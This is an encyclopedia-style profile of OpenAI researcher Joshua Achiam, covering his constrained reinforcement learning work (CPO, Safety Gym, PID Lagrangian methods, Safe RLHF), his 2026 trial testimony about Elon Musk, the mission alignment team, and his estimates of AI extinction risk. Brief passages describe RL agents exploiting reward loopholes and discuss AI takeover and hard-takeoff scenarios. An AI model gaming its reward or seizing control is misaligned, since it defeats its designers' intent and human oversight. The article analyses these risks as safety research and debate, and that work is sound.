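# Joshua Achiam: safe reinforcement learning, AI risk and OpenAI's mission alignment

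## Who is Joshua Achiam, and what was mission alignment at OpenAI?

Joshua Achiam is an artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2017 until July 2026. He began in safety research, studying how machines can learn by trial and error without doing damage. In September 2024 he became Head of Mission Alignment, a post that concerned OpenAI's conduct as a company more than how its models work. In his last months there, his title was Chief Futurist. He has also argued, mostly on the social network X, that AI safety deserves serious work and that people who expect AI to kill everyone within a few years are badly mistaken.

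### Physics, Berkeley and safety research

Achiam took bachelor's degrees in physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida because he wanted humanity to travel faster than light. He recalled in a talk to OpenAI's public forum (*Event Replay*, 2026) that around 2013 he decided artificial intelligence might solve such problems sooner than he could. He began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, just as researchers were noticing that deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, worked.

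His subject there was reinforcement learning (RL), training an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number its designers intend to reflect how well it is doing. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. To learn this way, an agent must try things whose results it does not yet know. This is harmless in a video game, but a robot arm that tries every possible movement will eventually hit someone. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm during training.

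Achiam says on the *About Me* page of his personal site that his research is mainly about safe exploration. He finished his doctorate in 2021 under Pieter Abbeel and Shankar Sastry, with a dissertation on exploration and safety in deep reinforcement learning. By then he had helped develop Constrained Policy Optimization (2017), an algorithm for keeping a learning agent within set limits, and Safety Gym (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing such algorithms.

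He did the later part of this work as an OpenAI employee. Achiam says his internship there began in the middle of 2017. The Verge's coverage of a trial at which he testified also gives the summer of that year (*Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*, 2026), but another court report gives September. He joined the full-time staff that December.

OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary, and the company's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Achiam used that version when an audience member at the forum asked him for a definition in February 2026. He thought the systems of the day might not be far from meeting it. One gap he named was the length of task that a model can finish on its own. He cited measurements by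 METR, an outside evaluator, which he summarized as tasks of five to ten hours at 50% reliability, with the length doubling about every seven months. METR has reported faster doubling for recent models.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave as people intend. An RL agent is a simple example of the difficulty, since it pursues the reward exactly as its designers wrote it, including any loopholes. Some researchers fear that a badly aligned AGI would pose an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Achiam and his critics disagree mainly about how large and how near that risk is.

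### Spinning Up in Deep RL

Achiam's most widely read technical work may be *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a teaching resource that OpenAI released in November 2018. He meant it for people who knew some mathematics and programming but had no way into the field, which at the time had plenty of research papers and few textbooks that covered them. It introduces the vocabulary of RL and the main families of algorithms, then derives the policy gradient, the formula for changing a program's policy to earn more reward. It also includes a reading list of important papers, exercises, and an essay on how to become a researcher. In the essay, Achiam warns that broken RL code usually runs without errors while the agent never learns, so a beginner has to understand an algorithm well enough to notice the failure.

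The code that came with it contains short, self-contained versions of six standard algorithms, from the simplest policy gradient method to Proximal Policy Optimization and Soft Actor-Critic, which were then among the strongest. Achiam wrote the code to be easy to read and left out some of the usual performance tricks. He acknowledges in the documentation that a few of the implementations therefore score somewhat below the best published results. The first release used the TensorFlow library, and OpenAI added PyTorch versions in 2020.

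Researchers learned from the code and also built on it. Xinyue Chen and colleagues based part of the code for REDQ, their 2021 algorithm, on the Soft Actor-Critic implementation in *Spinning Up*. The maintainers of Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of RL algorithms, include the course in their recommended resources for newcomers.

### The 2018 exchange with Elon Musk

In February 2018, when Achiam had been on the full-time staff for about two months, Elon Musk told OpenAI's employees at a meeting that he was leaving its board. Achiam's exchange with Musk at that meeting became public through a lawsuit. Musk had sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI called Achiam as a witness on May 13, the last day of testimony.

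The detailed account of the meeting comes from Achiam, as reported by Local News Matters. About 50 or 60 people were in the room, almost the whole company. Musk explained that he had a conflict of interest because Tesla was about to expand its AI work and would be recruiting engineers whom OpenAI might want. He also said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against Google's DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if he set off a race. Achiam told Musk that racing to AGI was unsafe, because so much about it was unknown and it would be reckless to build it before making sure it was safe. Achiam said Musk became defensive and called him a "jackass".

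At the next all-hands meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small golden trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (*那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了*, 2026) identifies the givers as Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found the rival laboratory Anthropic, and David Luan, who later led Amazon's AGI lab. OpenAI's lawyers brought the trophy to court, but the judge would not admit it into evidence.

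According to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*, Musk had testified earlier in the trial that he had possibly called an employee a jackass, but said that he does not lose his temper and that people sometimes need strong language to get them out of their comfort zone. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported something closer to a denial, in which Musk said he might have told someone in a friendly way not to be a jackass, but had not called anyone one. Achiam rejected the claim that the remark was friendly and thought Musk was upset at being challenged.

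Achiam had an interest in OpenAI winning. He was testifying for his employer, he praised its leaders warmly, and under cross-examination he put his equity in the company at more than $10 million. The trophy is better evidence than anyone's memory of an eight-year-old conversation, since his colleagues would probably not have made it unless Musk had used the word. It cannot show whether Musk said "you are" or "don't be", or whether his plans for Tesla were as reckless as Achiam thought. The jury did not settle these questions. It sided with OpenAI in less than two hours. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late.

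### The mission alignment team

In the years after that meeting, Achiam turned his attention away from algorithms. He told the forum in 2026 that he had come to think some questions about what is safe have no technical answer, because they depend on what risks a society is willing to accept, and people have to settle that by talking to one another.

Altman made Achiam Head of Mission Alignment on September 25, 2024, just after the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two senior researchers had said they were leaving. Altman described the job as working across the company to get all the pieces right, including culture, so that OpenAI could achieve its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team had six or seven members.

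Some of Achiam's work in the post resembled policy research. The topics he has listed are the effects of AI on international security, ways for philanthropies to use AI to help people, and new kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks might miss. After OpenAI restructured itself in October 2025, creating a nonprofit foundation with a stake of roughly $130 billion, it had Achiam and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explain the change to members of its forum. 秦 (2026), in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, adds that Achiam worked with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, on government regulation that would fit the mission.

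The team's name was easy to confuse with technical alignment, which concerns whether a model does what its makers and users intend. Mission alignment concerned whether the company's decisions served the purpose it professes. If a model followed every instruction while the company that sold it enriched a handful of people, only mission alignment would have failed. OpenAI treats alignment research as a separate line of work. In its job notice *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, the company asks for someone to run its projects, track who in the wider field is working on what, and organize fellowships and collaborations.

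Several reporters nonetheless took Achiam's group for a model-safety team. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, wrote that OpenAI had formed it to keep its models safe and in line with human values, and counted it as the second core safety unit the company had closed. The first was Superalignment, a technical alignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that OpenAI set up in 2023 to research how to control AI far more capable than people, and dissolved in 2024. The mistake is understandable because Achiam had a background in safety research and counted new classes of risk among his topics, but his team was not running a program of experiments on models when OpenAI closed it.

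Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken up the group in the preceding weeks, about 16 months after announcing it, and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. A spokesperson called this a routine reorganization at a fast-moving company and said the members were doing similar work, but did not say where. OpenAI described the team as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* described a more substantial role, which included checking that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with what it claimed to stand for.

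Critics saw the closure as part of a pattern. 爱范儿 compared it to the closures of Superalignment and of AGI Readiness, a group that had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. It remarked that the people whose job was to remind everyone of the mission were gone, while the company assured everyone that their work continued. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, reported that Achiam had lost a power to review new products before launch. That claim is doubtful, because Achiam mentions no such power in his own account of the job, and it fits poorly with a small team that worked on philanthropy and public explanation. The critics have a stronger point about how OpenAI's description of the work changed. In 2024 Altman gave Achiam a brief that covered the whole company, including its culture. By 2026 OpenAI was describing a team that helped people understand the mission,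 a much narrower role than helping the company keep to it.

### Chief Futurist

In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam said that in his new role he would study how the world will change in response to AI, looking for possible problems early enough for people to act on them and for possible benefits that people could speed up. He named one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had spent his career in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. Achiam divided the subject into social, economic, scientific and security effects, and hoped to publish an essay on one of them about every two weeks.

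He began with security, writing a paper with Pruet, Anna Makanju and Jonathan Reiber on how AI could change relations between states. Sasha Baker, who headed national security policy at OpenAI, said its central idea was that uncertainty about AI is itself a strategic danger. Forecasts differ so widely that governments are tempted to wait for better evidence. Meanwhile, the gap grows between what AI systems can do and what armies and ministries use them for. If one state closes that gap quickly, the balance of power can shift faster than its rivals planned for.

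He used chess to explain a second argument about computing power to the forum. A program that looks ten moves ahead will nearly always beat one that looks five moves ahead. AI models also tend to answer hard questions better when they have more time to work on them, which uses more computing power. So a country with much more computing power might get better strategic advice than its rival. Each side then has a reason to match or outdo the other, and a state that pulls far ahead starts to look threatening. Achiam compared the position to the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists had to work out how to back away from a nuclear crisis, and he wanted similar research on "off ramps" for AI. The chess analogy is weaker than it looks, because chess has fixed rules and hides nothing from either player, whereas a government planning against another has to guess at its aims and means. Achiam said the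 question needed systematic study, and that turning very long thinking time into better results would take more research.

He was less alarmed about the economy, though he noted that farming had spread over millennia and industry over centuries, while AI had gone from near-gibberish conversation to work on open research problems between 2015 and 2025. He favored new or larger social safety nets in case markets did not adapt that quickly. He also wanted AI tools to be widely available and people to know how to use them, so that those whose work was changing could benefit.

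### Departure

Achiam held the post for less than six months. In early July 2026 he announced online that he would leave on the 24th. He gave no particular reason, but said he had thought about leaving for a long time and the moment felt right. "The world is in on the secret now," he wrote, adding that it seemed possible to work on the mission from outside a frontier laboratory. He also expected a day when meeting everyone's basic needs would no longer be a problem to solve, and when people would be embarrassed to have set the bar so low.

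Others offered their own explanations for his departure. 吕 saw it as another sign that commercial interests were crowding out safety as OpenAI prepared to go public. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed it among a series of departures that included the heads of ethics and of safety systems and the chief revenue officer. An unnamed source in that article called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, while Brockman presented them as a change of corporate focus. None of these explanations is based on anything Achiam said. Two months before he resigned, he testified to a jury that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea that he left in protest, although his large holding in the company also gave him a reason to leave politely.

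He said at the time that he did not know what he would do next. On August 4 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz posted *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), a podcast conversation about AI hacking, AI that improves itself, and Achiam's suggestion that society may already have entered an age of AGI without fully noticing. The firm still described him as OpenAI's Chief Futurist. OpenAI had named no successor when he announced his departure, but a new team there soon took up some of his questions. On August 20 Ball launched a blog for this Strategic Futures team with the post *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). The small group asks how a free society should reorganize itself to preserve individual rights and agency.

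## How did he try to make reinforcement learning safe, and did it work?

Achiam tried to make reinforcement learning safer by measuring harm separately from success and limiting the harm. He built a 2017 algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), on this idea. It did well in its first tests but poorly in harder ones that he helped design two years later. He then worked on improving the simpler method that had beaten it. Researchers still use separate limits on harm, and some now train language models with them.

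### Limits instead of penalties

Achiam and his co-authors explained the idea in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL, the designer fixes the fine before training starts. If the fares are high enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained RL, the designer chooses an acceptable rate of collisions, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

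The mathematical version is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost, which might be 1 if it is somewhere unsafe and 0 otherwise. The return J(π) is the total reward that an agent following policy π can expect, and the cost return J_C(π) is the total cost it can expect. CPO discounts the future in both totals, so a reward or cost t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its full value, with γ slightly below 1. The problem is to

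maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit that the designer chose. If there are several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost and limit.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed how badly a fixed penalty can work. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", for running around a wide circle and penalized it whenever it left a narrow strip through the middle, so most of the circle was out of bounds. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant pursued the reward and went out of bounds a great deal. With a weight of 5, it stayed in bounds but never learned to earn any reward. A value in between may work, but a designer can't calculate it from the desired level of safety before training. Even a penalty that produces a safe agent in the end may allow a lot of harm during training.

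### How CPO works

Achiam developed CPO with David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel. They wanted every policy the agent used during training to stay within the limit, including the early ones. CPO therefore has to predict whether a new policy will do so before the agent tries it, using data from the old policy. It estimates how the new policy's actions would change the cost in the states that the old policy visits. This estimate, called a surrogate, is accurate only if the two policies behave similarly, so CPO also caps how much the policy can change in one update.

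1. The agent runs its current policy and records the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. From these records the algorithm estimates g, the direction of change in the network's weights that raises reward fastest, and b, the direction that raises cost fastest. It also estimates c, the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit, which is negative if the agent is within it.
3. It treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the change in weights, x. It then looks for the x that makes gᵀx as large as possible while keeping c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The matrix H translates a change in weights into a change in behavior, averaged over the states the agent visited, and δ is the cap on that change.
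4. The solution is x = (1/λ)H⁻¹(g − νb). The number ν acts as the penalty on cost, and λ sets the length of the step. CPO works out both afresh at every update, so the designer never has to guess a penalty.
5. If the policy is so far over the limit that no step within the cap would bring it back, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that only lowers cost.
6. Because the straight-line estimates are approximate, CPO checks the proposed step against the recorded data and shrinks it until the surrogate cost and the change in behavior are both within bounds. This is a backtracking line search.

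The 2017 version also had a safety margin. In most of the experiments, a small neural network learned to estimate the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps, and the algorithm added that probability to the cost.

### The first experiments

The team tested CPO on a simple point robot, the ant and a humanoid. They used the circle task and a gathering task, in which the robot collected apples and had to avoid bombs. They compared CPO with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which takes similar capped steps but ignores costs, and with primal-dual optimization, a Lagrangian method. A Lagrangian method enforces the limit through a penalty that it carries over from one update to the next, raising the penalty while the agent is over the limit and lowering it otherwise. The team had primal-dual optimization take the same capped steps as CPO, so the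 comparison was a fair test of the two ways of setting the penalty.

TRPO exceeded the limits, which confirmed that the tasks rewarded unsafe behavior. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, and almost exactly at it for the point robot. Primal-dual optimization usually reached a safe policy eventually, but often over- or under-corrected first. In the ant's circle task, it looked safe until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and its cost rose too quickly for the penalty to keep up. Starting with a penalty of 1,000 kept the point robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

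These comparisons mostly used the cost with the safety margin included, because CPO limited that cost. In a separate test on the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without the margin and did better with it.

### What the guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues described CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind to guarantee that every policy would come close to meeting the limit. They proved that if CPO solves its update problem exactly, the new policy's cost return exceeds the limit by at most

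√(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)².

In each state, the new policy's choice of action may lead to more or less future cost, on average, than the old policy's. ε is the size of the largest such difference across all states.

Achiam and his co-authors did not put numbers into the formula. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows an excess of about 1,400. If an agent incurs a cost of at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100, so the guarantee does not limit its cost in this case. The experiments used the same δ with γ = 0.995. With the same ε, the bound is then about 5,600 and the largest possible total is 200.

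A smaller ε tightens the bound in proportion, and ε shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. But at γ = 0.99, ε would have to fall below about 0.07 before the bound ruled anything out. That is hard to ensure, because δ limits only the average change in behavior, while ε depends on the single worst state. "Constrained Policy Optimization" also derives a stricter update that in theory would never break the limit, but sets it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical. The case for CPO therefore depended on its experiments.

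### Safety Gym

In November 2019 Achiam, Amodei and Alex Ray, a colleague at OpenAI, introduced a much harder set of tests in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Ray and Achiam contributed equally. Until then researchers had mostly tested their algorithms in their own environments, which made the results hard to compare.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point can turn and move on a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with twelve controls between them. The robots must reach a goal, press the correct button or push a box to a target. Depending on the environment, safety violations include entering marked danger zones, disturbing fragile vases, touching pillars, pressing the wrong button or getting in the way of moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained levels, one more cluttered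 than the other, which makes 18 environments. Another nine without constraints are for debugging. The layout changes every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

Ray and colleagues proposed three measurements: average return per episode, average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. The cost rate matters most for safe exploration because it includes all the harm an agent did while learning. They tested five algorithms with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, training each three times in every environment. The scores below are averages over the 18 environments, relative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) without constraints. "Violation" counts only cost above the limit.

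| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO's violations were about 41% lower than PPO's, while the Lagrangian methods almost eliminated them. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but the paper's ranking placed any agent that broke the limit below every agent that kept to it. None of the algorithms trained Doggo to walk both safely and usefully. CPO's violations were slightly worse than those of unconstrained PPO, and the Lagrangian methods kept Doggo close to its limit but achieved almost nothing, with returns of 0.054 and zero.

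The authors acknowledged that this contradicted the 2017 result, and blamed approximation errors in CPO and harder environments. In his dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) attributed the failure to the surrogate cost, which CPO had kept within the limit but which was a poor estimate of the real cost. A Lagrangian method probably copes better with such errors because its penalty keeps growing while the measured cost is too high, whereas CPO restarts its calculation at each update and can repeat the same mistake.

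The comparison was not entirely fair to CPO. Ray and colleagues left out the network that predicted unsafe states, which had offset nearly all of CPO's approximation error in 2017. They also tuned each algorithm by hand and warned that the scores might not reflect the best performance of any of them. But the gap is very large, and Achiam had no obvious motive to make his own algorithm look bad.

### Damping the penalty

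Achiam's next paper started from that result and addressed the main weakness of the Lagrangian approach. The standard rule adds K_I·(J_C − d) to the penalty at each update, where K_I is a learning rate, J_C is the cost and d is its limit, and never lets the penalty go below zero. The penalty therefore keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling. It peaks when the cost returns to the limit, and so pushes the cost well below the limit. The penalty then falls for too long, and the cost overshoots again.

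Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as a familiar problem in control engineering. A controller that responds only to the sum of past errors, known as integral control, tends to oscillate. Engineers commonly use a PID controller instead, which also responds to the present error and to how fast it is changing. The new rule sets the penalty to

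max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂),

where Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running sum of past excesses, and ∂ is the recent rise in cost, counted as zero if the cost is falling. The K's are gains, which set the strength of each term. The first term makes the penalty drop as soon as the cost does, and the last raises it before the cost reaches the limit. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

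The team added the rule to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym. In one of Doggo's button tasks, the cost swung above and below the limit under the ordinary method. Adding the K_P term stopped the swings and kept returns good. In all four environments where the team varied K_I, the K_P term reduced total violations whenever K_I was below 0.1. A large K_I alone could also steady the cost, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the agent's returns fell. The K_D term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

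Later tests have been less favorable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID and ordinary versions, even after considerable tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate in a task where a car pushes a box rose from 51% to nearly 100% as K_D fell from 1 to 0.001. PID control also seems less robust with several limits at once, since *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings was fairly stable. These papers all promote alternatives, and the 2020 claim of robustness was mainly about K_I, but PID control evidently still needs careful tuning.

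It also doesn't make learning harmless, because algorithms of this general type must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, as Ray and colleagues had already pointed out. That may be tolerable when the harm is wear on a robot's joints, but not when it is an accident that must never happen.

### Do constraints only move the alignment problem?

Even a perfect algorithm would enforce only the limits its designers wrote down. Designers often get reward functions wrong, and they can get cost functions wrong in the same ways, for example by forgetting a kind of harm. On this view, constrained RL doesn't solve the alignment problem, because designers must still specify the cost function correctly.

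Ray and colleagues replied that constraints are compatible with using human feedback to learn what people want, since the techniques that learn a reward function from human judgments can also learn a cost function. They also conjectured that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling one product is of little use in teaching a robot to assemble another, whereas a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

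This is a good reason to keep the two separate, but the paper did not test it. The simulator supplies Safety Gym's costs, so the experiments measure how well an algorithm obeys a given limit but don't test whether anyone can write the right one. Achiam conceded in 2021 that Safety Gym could not establish whether a real system was safe, and called its hazards crude. He then argued that AI safety should borrow more from established engineering practice.

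Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, gave an example of how a cost limit can miss differences in severity. Neither a limit on expected cost nor Safety Gym's cost rate distinguishes a few severe incidents from many mild ones with the same total cost. One of their simulated agents stays in a forbidden zone for eight steps in a row while another only brushes its edge, yet their total costs are similar. They proposed also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. That would catch this failure, but designers would still have to anticipate other failures, so the objection still holds for hand-written costs.

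### Where the methods stand now

CPO is now used mainly as a standard for comparison. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write that methods like CPO have strong theory but need heavy computation, and that simpler methods can do as well or better, citing the Safety Gym results. They also criticize Lagrangian methods for responding late to violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches both approaches and warns that a Lagrangian method does not guarantee zero violations during learning, so physical systems often need other safeguards.

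Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, has more robots, tasks and algorithms. In November 2026, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* used four Safety-Gymnasium tasks to compare its method with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and others. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) extends this kind of comparison from robots to practical problems in operations research.

The idea has spread most widely in language models. Developers commonly train these with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer. A single score for each answer mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns two scores from separate human judgments. It then maximizes the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a threshold, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian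 Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains. This combines the constrained problem from 2017 with a learned cost function, as Ray and colleagues had recommended.

Safe RLHF seems to help. In tests reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained with PPO on helpfulness alone beat the starting model on harmlessness 60.7% of the time. Safe RLHF raised that to 76.5%, and raised the win rate on helpfulness from 72.5% to 79.4%. According to the paper, helpfulness and harmlessness partly go together in language, whereas a robot in Safety Gym usually has to give up speed to avoid collisions. So these results do not show that the algorithms have become better at handling a real conflict between reward and safety.

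The old difficulties also arise with language models. Developers release the model they have when training ends, so if a method oscillates around its limit, that model may violate it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a version of the Lagrangian method meant to stabilize by the end of training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and requires every policy that runs during training to meet all the harmlessness limits, much as CPO was supposed to do for robots. Safety during training matters more when a model is learning from live users or acting in the world than when only graders see its harmful drafts.

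## How likely does he think an AI catastrophe is, and why does he fault both camps?

Achiam thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and that people should work to prevent one. But in about 2022 he put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at one in a million. He then expected AGI to take roughly another decade. By 2026 he thought it was very close or had perhaps already arrived, but he does not seem to have published a new estimate of the risk.

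### The estimates

Many of his early posts appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024), a critical compilation that Achiam checked in draft for major errors. Mowshowitz writes about AI and believes that AGI would end badly by default. The compilation includes three claims about probability:

- The chance that everyone is dead in 10 years is "extremely small (1e-6)", or one in a million.
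- The chance that everyone is dead in 100 years is "much less than 100%".
- Anyone who gives a probability of 5–10% or more that AGI will "immediately and intentionally kill everyone" is "absolutely not thinking clearly".

The compilation does not date these claims. Mowshowitz takes the ten years to end in 2032, which would place the first two in 2022. The third comes from a thread advising effective altruists, whose movement funds much work on AI risk, not to seek power. It is probably also from 2022, since on November 12 of that year Achiam similarly complained that the timelines and probabilities people claimed were "way, way out of connection to reality".

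The hundred-year claim is very weak, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could agree with it. The attack on 5–10% is also narrower than it sounds, because Achiam was talking only about an AGI that kills everyone at once and on purpose. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Those researchers do not necessarily disagree with Achiam, because their answers could include accidents, wars and slow loss of control.

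### Can anyone be that sure?

Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the figure of one in a million, because it leaves almost no room for Achiam's whole picture of AI to be wrong. Suppose Achiam allowed a 1% chance that his picture was wrong. To keep the total risk of extinction at one in a million, he would have to believe that even in that case the risk was no more than one in 10,000.

In *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, an essay he had posted by November 2022, Achiam compared two pictures of the future. In the first, the future is like a chaotic system, and small decisions made now determine whether everything is saved or lost. The second resembles statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, in which individual motions average out. On this view, many AI systems develop gradually, and the worst outcomes are improbable. Achiam put himself at about 10% for the first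 view and 90% for the second, and said it was still unsettled whether people who hold the first are right.

If the 10% is a probability, his total can stay at or below one in a million only if the first view implies a risk of no more than one in 100,000 over the ten years. Few people who hold that view would accept such a low number. The two figures don't quite contradict each other, because Achiam may have meant a blend of the two pictures, and the essay is about the long-term future.

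A better defense of his estimate is that it covers only the case where everyone is physically dead by 2032. It doesn't count a world where people are alive but have lost control of their future by then, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that this made the number less unreasonable. In the comments on *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* at LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, one reader thought an AI takeover would probably kill billions but leave some people alive. That reader asked Achiam for the probability of a violent takeover if AGI arrived by 2032, which would be a more useful number.

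One in a million seems much too confident, even for this narrow event, because the steps to an AI catastrophe are not independent. Five independent steps with a chance of about 6% each would come to one in a million. But if AGI arrived early and improved quickly, people would have less time to prepare, and several of the other steps would become more likely.

### The risks he accepts

Achiam has always said that x-risk from AI is real, and in March 2021 he described himself as "one of the x-risk people". He disagrees with many of the others about how a catastrophe would happen. In one of his scenarios, people ask a helpful and aligned AGI to solve a scientific problem, and the solution lets them build a superweapon. In his thread of November 12, 2022, he argued that even a truly aligned AGI could fail to warn them, because it cannot see what they are building if they divide up the information.

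He also worries that people could deliberately misuse AI, and that AI systems could come to run so much of the world, in ways nobody can explain, that many things fail together. In April 2023 he endorsed the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some technologies could make mass destruction so easy that civilization would not survive without much stronger safeguards. He said AGI made various existential risks more likely even if it never produced exotic nanotechnology.

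Achiam also thought it moderately plausible that humanity would gradually change into something else, and he complained that most discussions of x-risk ignored this possibility. One person might see such a future as an existential catastrophe and another as a utopia, so a single probability of doom hides a disagreement about values. In August 2023 he called *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with his AI assistant, the only AI movie that correctly predicts the future. He said it showed a world where fairly ordinary alignment methods work well enough to avoid doom, but the AIs come to want their own lives and leave.

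Mowshowitz was less worried than Achiam about some of this. He would happily accept the risk from superweapons if people otherwise had AI under control. He mostly counted gradual transformations as successes, though he was unsure which of them would be valuable. He did not share Achiam's confidence in *Her*. He argued that writers arrange fictional worlds to tell human stories, and that the film is better evidence of how people would react to AI than of what AI would do.

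### Against the dismissers

In April 2023 Achiam criticized Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent skeptic of existential risk, for dismissing the possibility of a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses people within days or weeks. Achiam agreed that this was extremely unlikely, but thought that calling it utterly impossible was the sort of thing a character says just before the disaster. In June he said it made little sense to argue for or against existential risk as a whole, and that people should instead discuss how likely particular scenarios are, since nobody knows what will happen.

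By March 23, 2024, he thought opinion had moved too far toward "everything is fine". He called unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible", and thought it even worse when people held it because LeCun had told them to. In the same post he said total doomerism was baseless and the arguments for it generally poor.

Achiam's preference for particular scenarios is good for finding specific dangers to work on, but it will underestimate the total risk if the worst dangers are ones nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz pointed out that people who add up only the disasters they can describe tend to assume that everything else turns out well. Mowshowitz himself believes a good outcome will happen only if people engineer it. Much of his disagreement with Achiam comes from these different default assumptions.

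### Against the doomers

Achiam made his longest case against the pessimists in the thread of November 12, 2022. He presented himself as a friendly half-insider who had worked on safety for years and had many friends among the people he was criticizing. He thought bottlenecks in many fields would prevent an AI from reaching superhuman performance in the first week after it began improving itself, though they might not take decades to overcome.

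In April 2023 he said more strongly that physics largely rules out a hard takeoff. Buteau's *Lessons from Joshua Achiam* summarizes a related argument from a 2026 interview, that a given amount of energy and space can support only so much computation. According to that summary, Achiam called this a conjecture and could not say how far current systems were from the limit. That uncertainty weakens the argument considerably, because a ceiling on intelligence prevents a dangerous jump only if it is close to the level of present systems. The argument about bottlenecks is therefore better.

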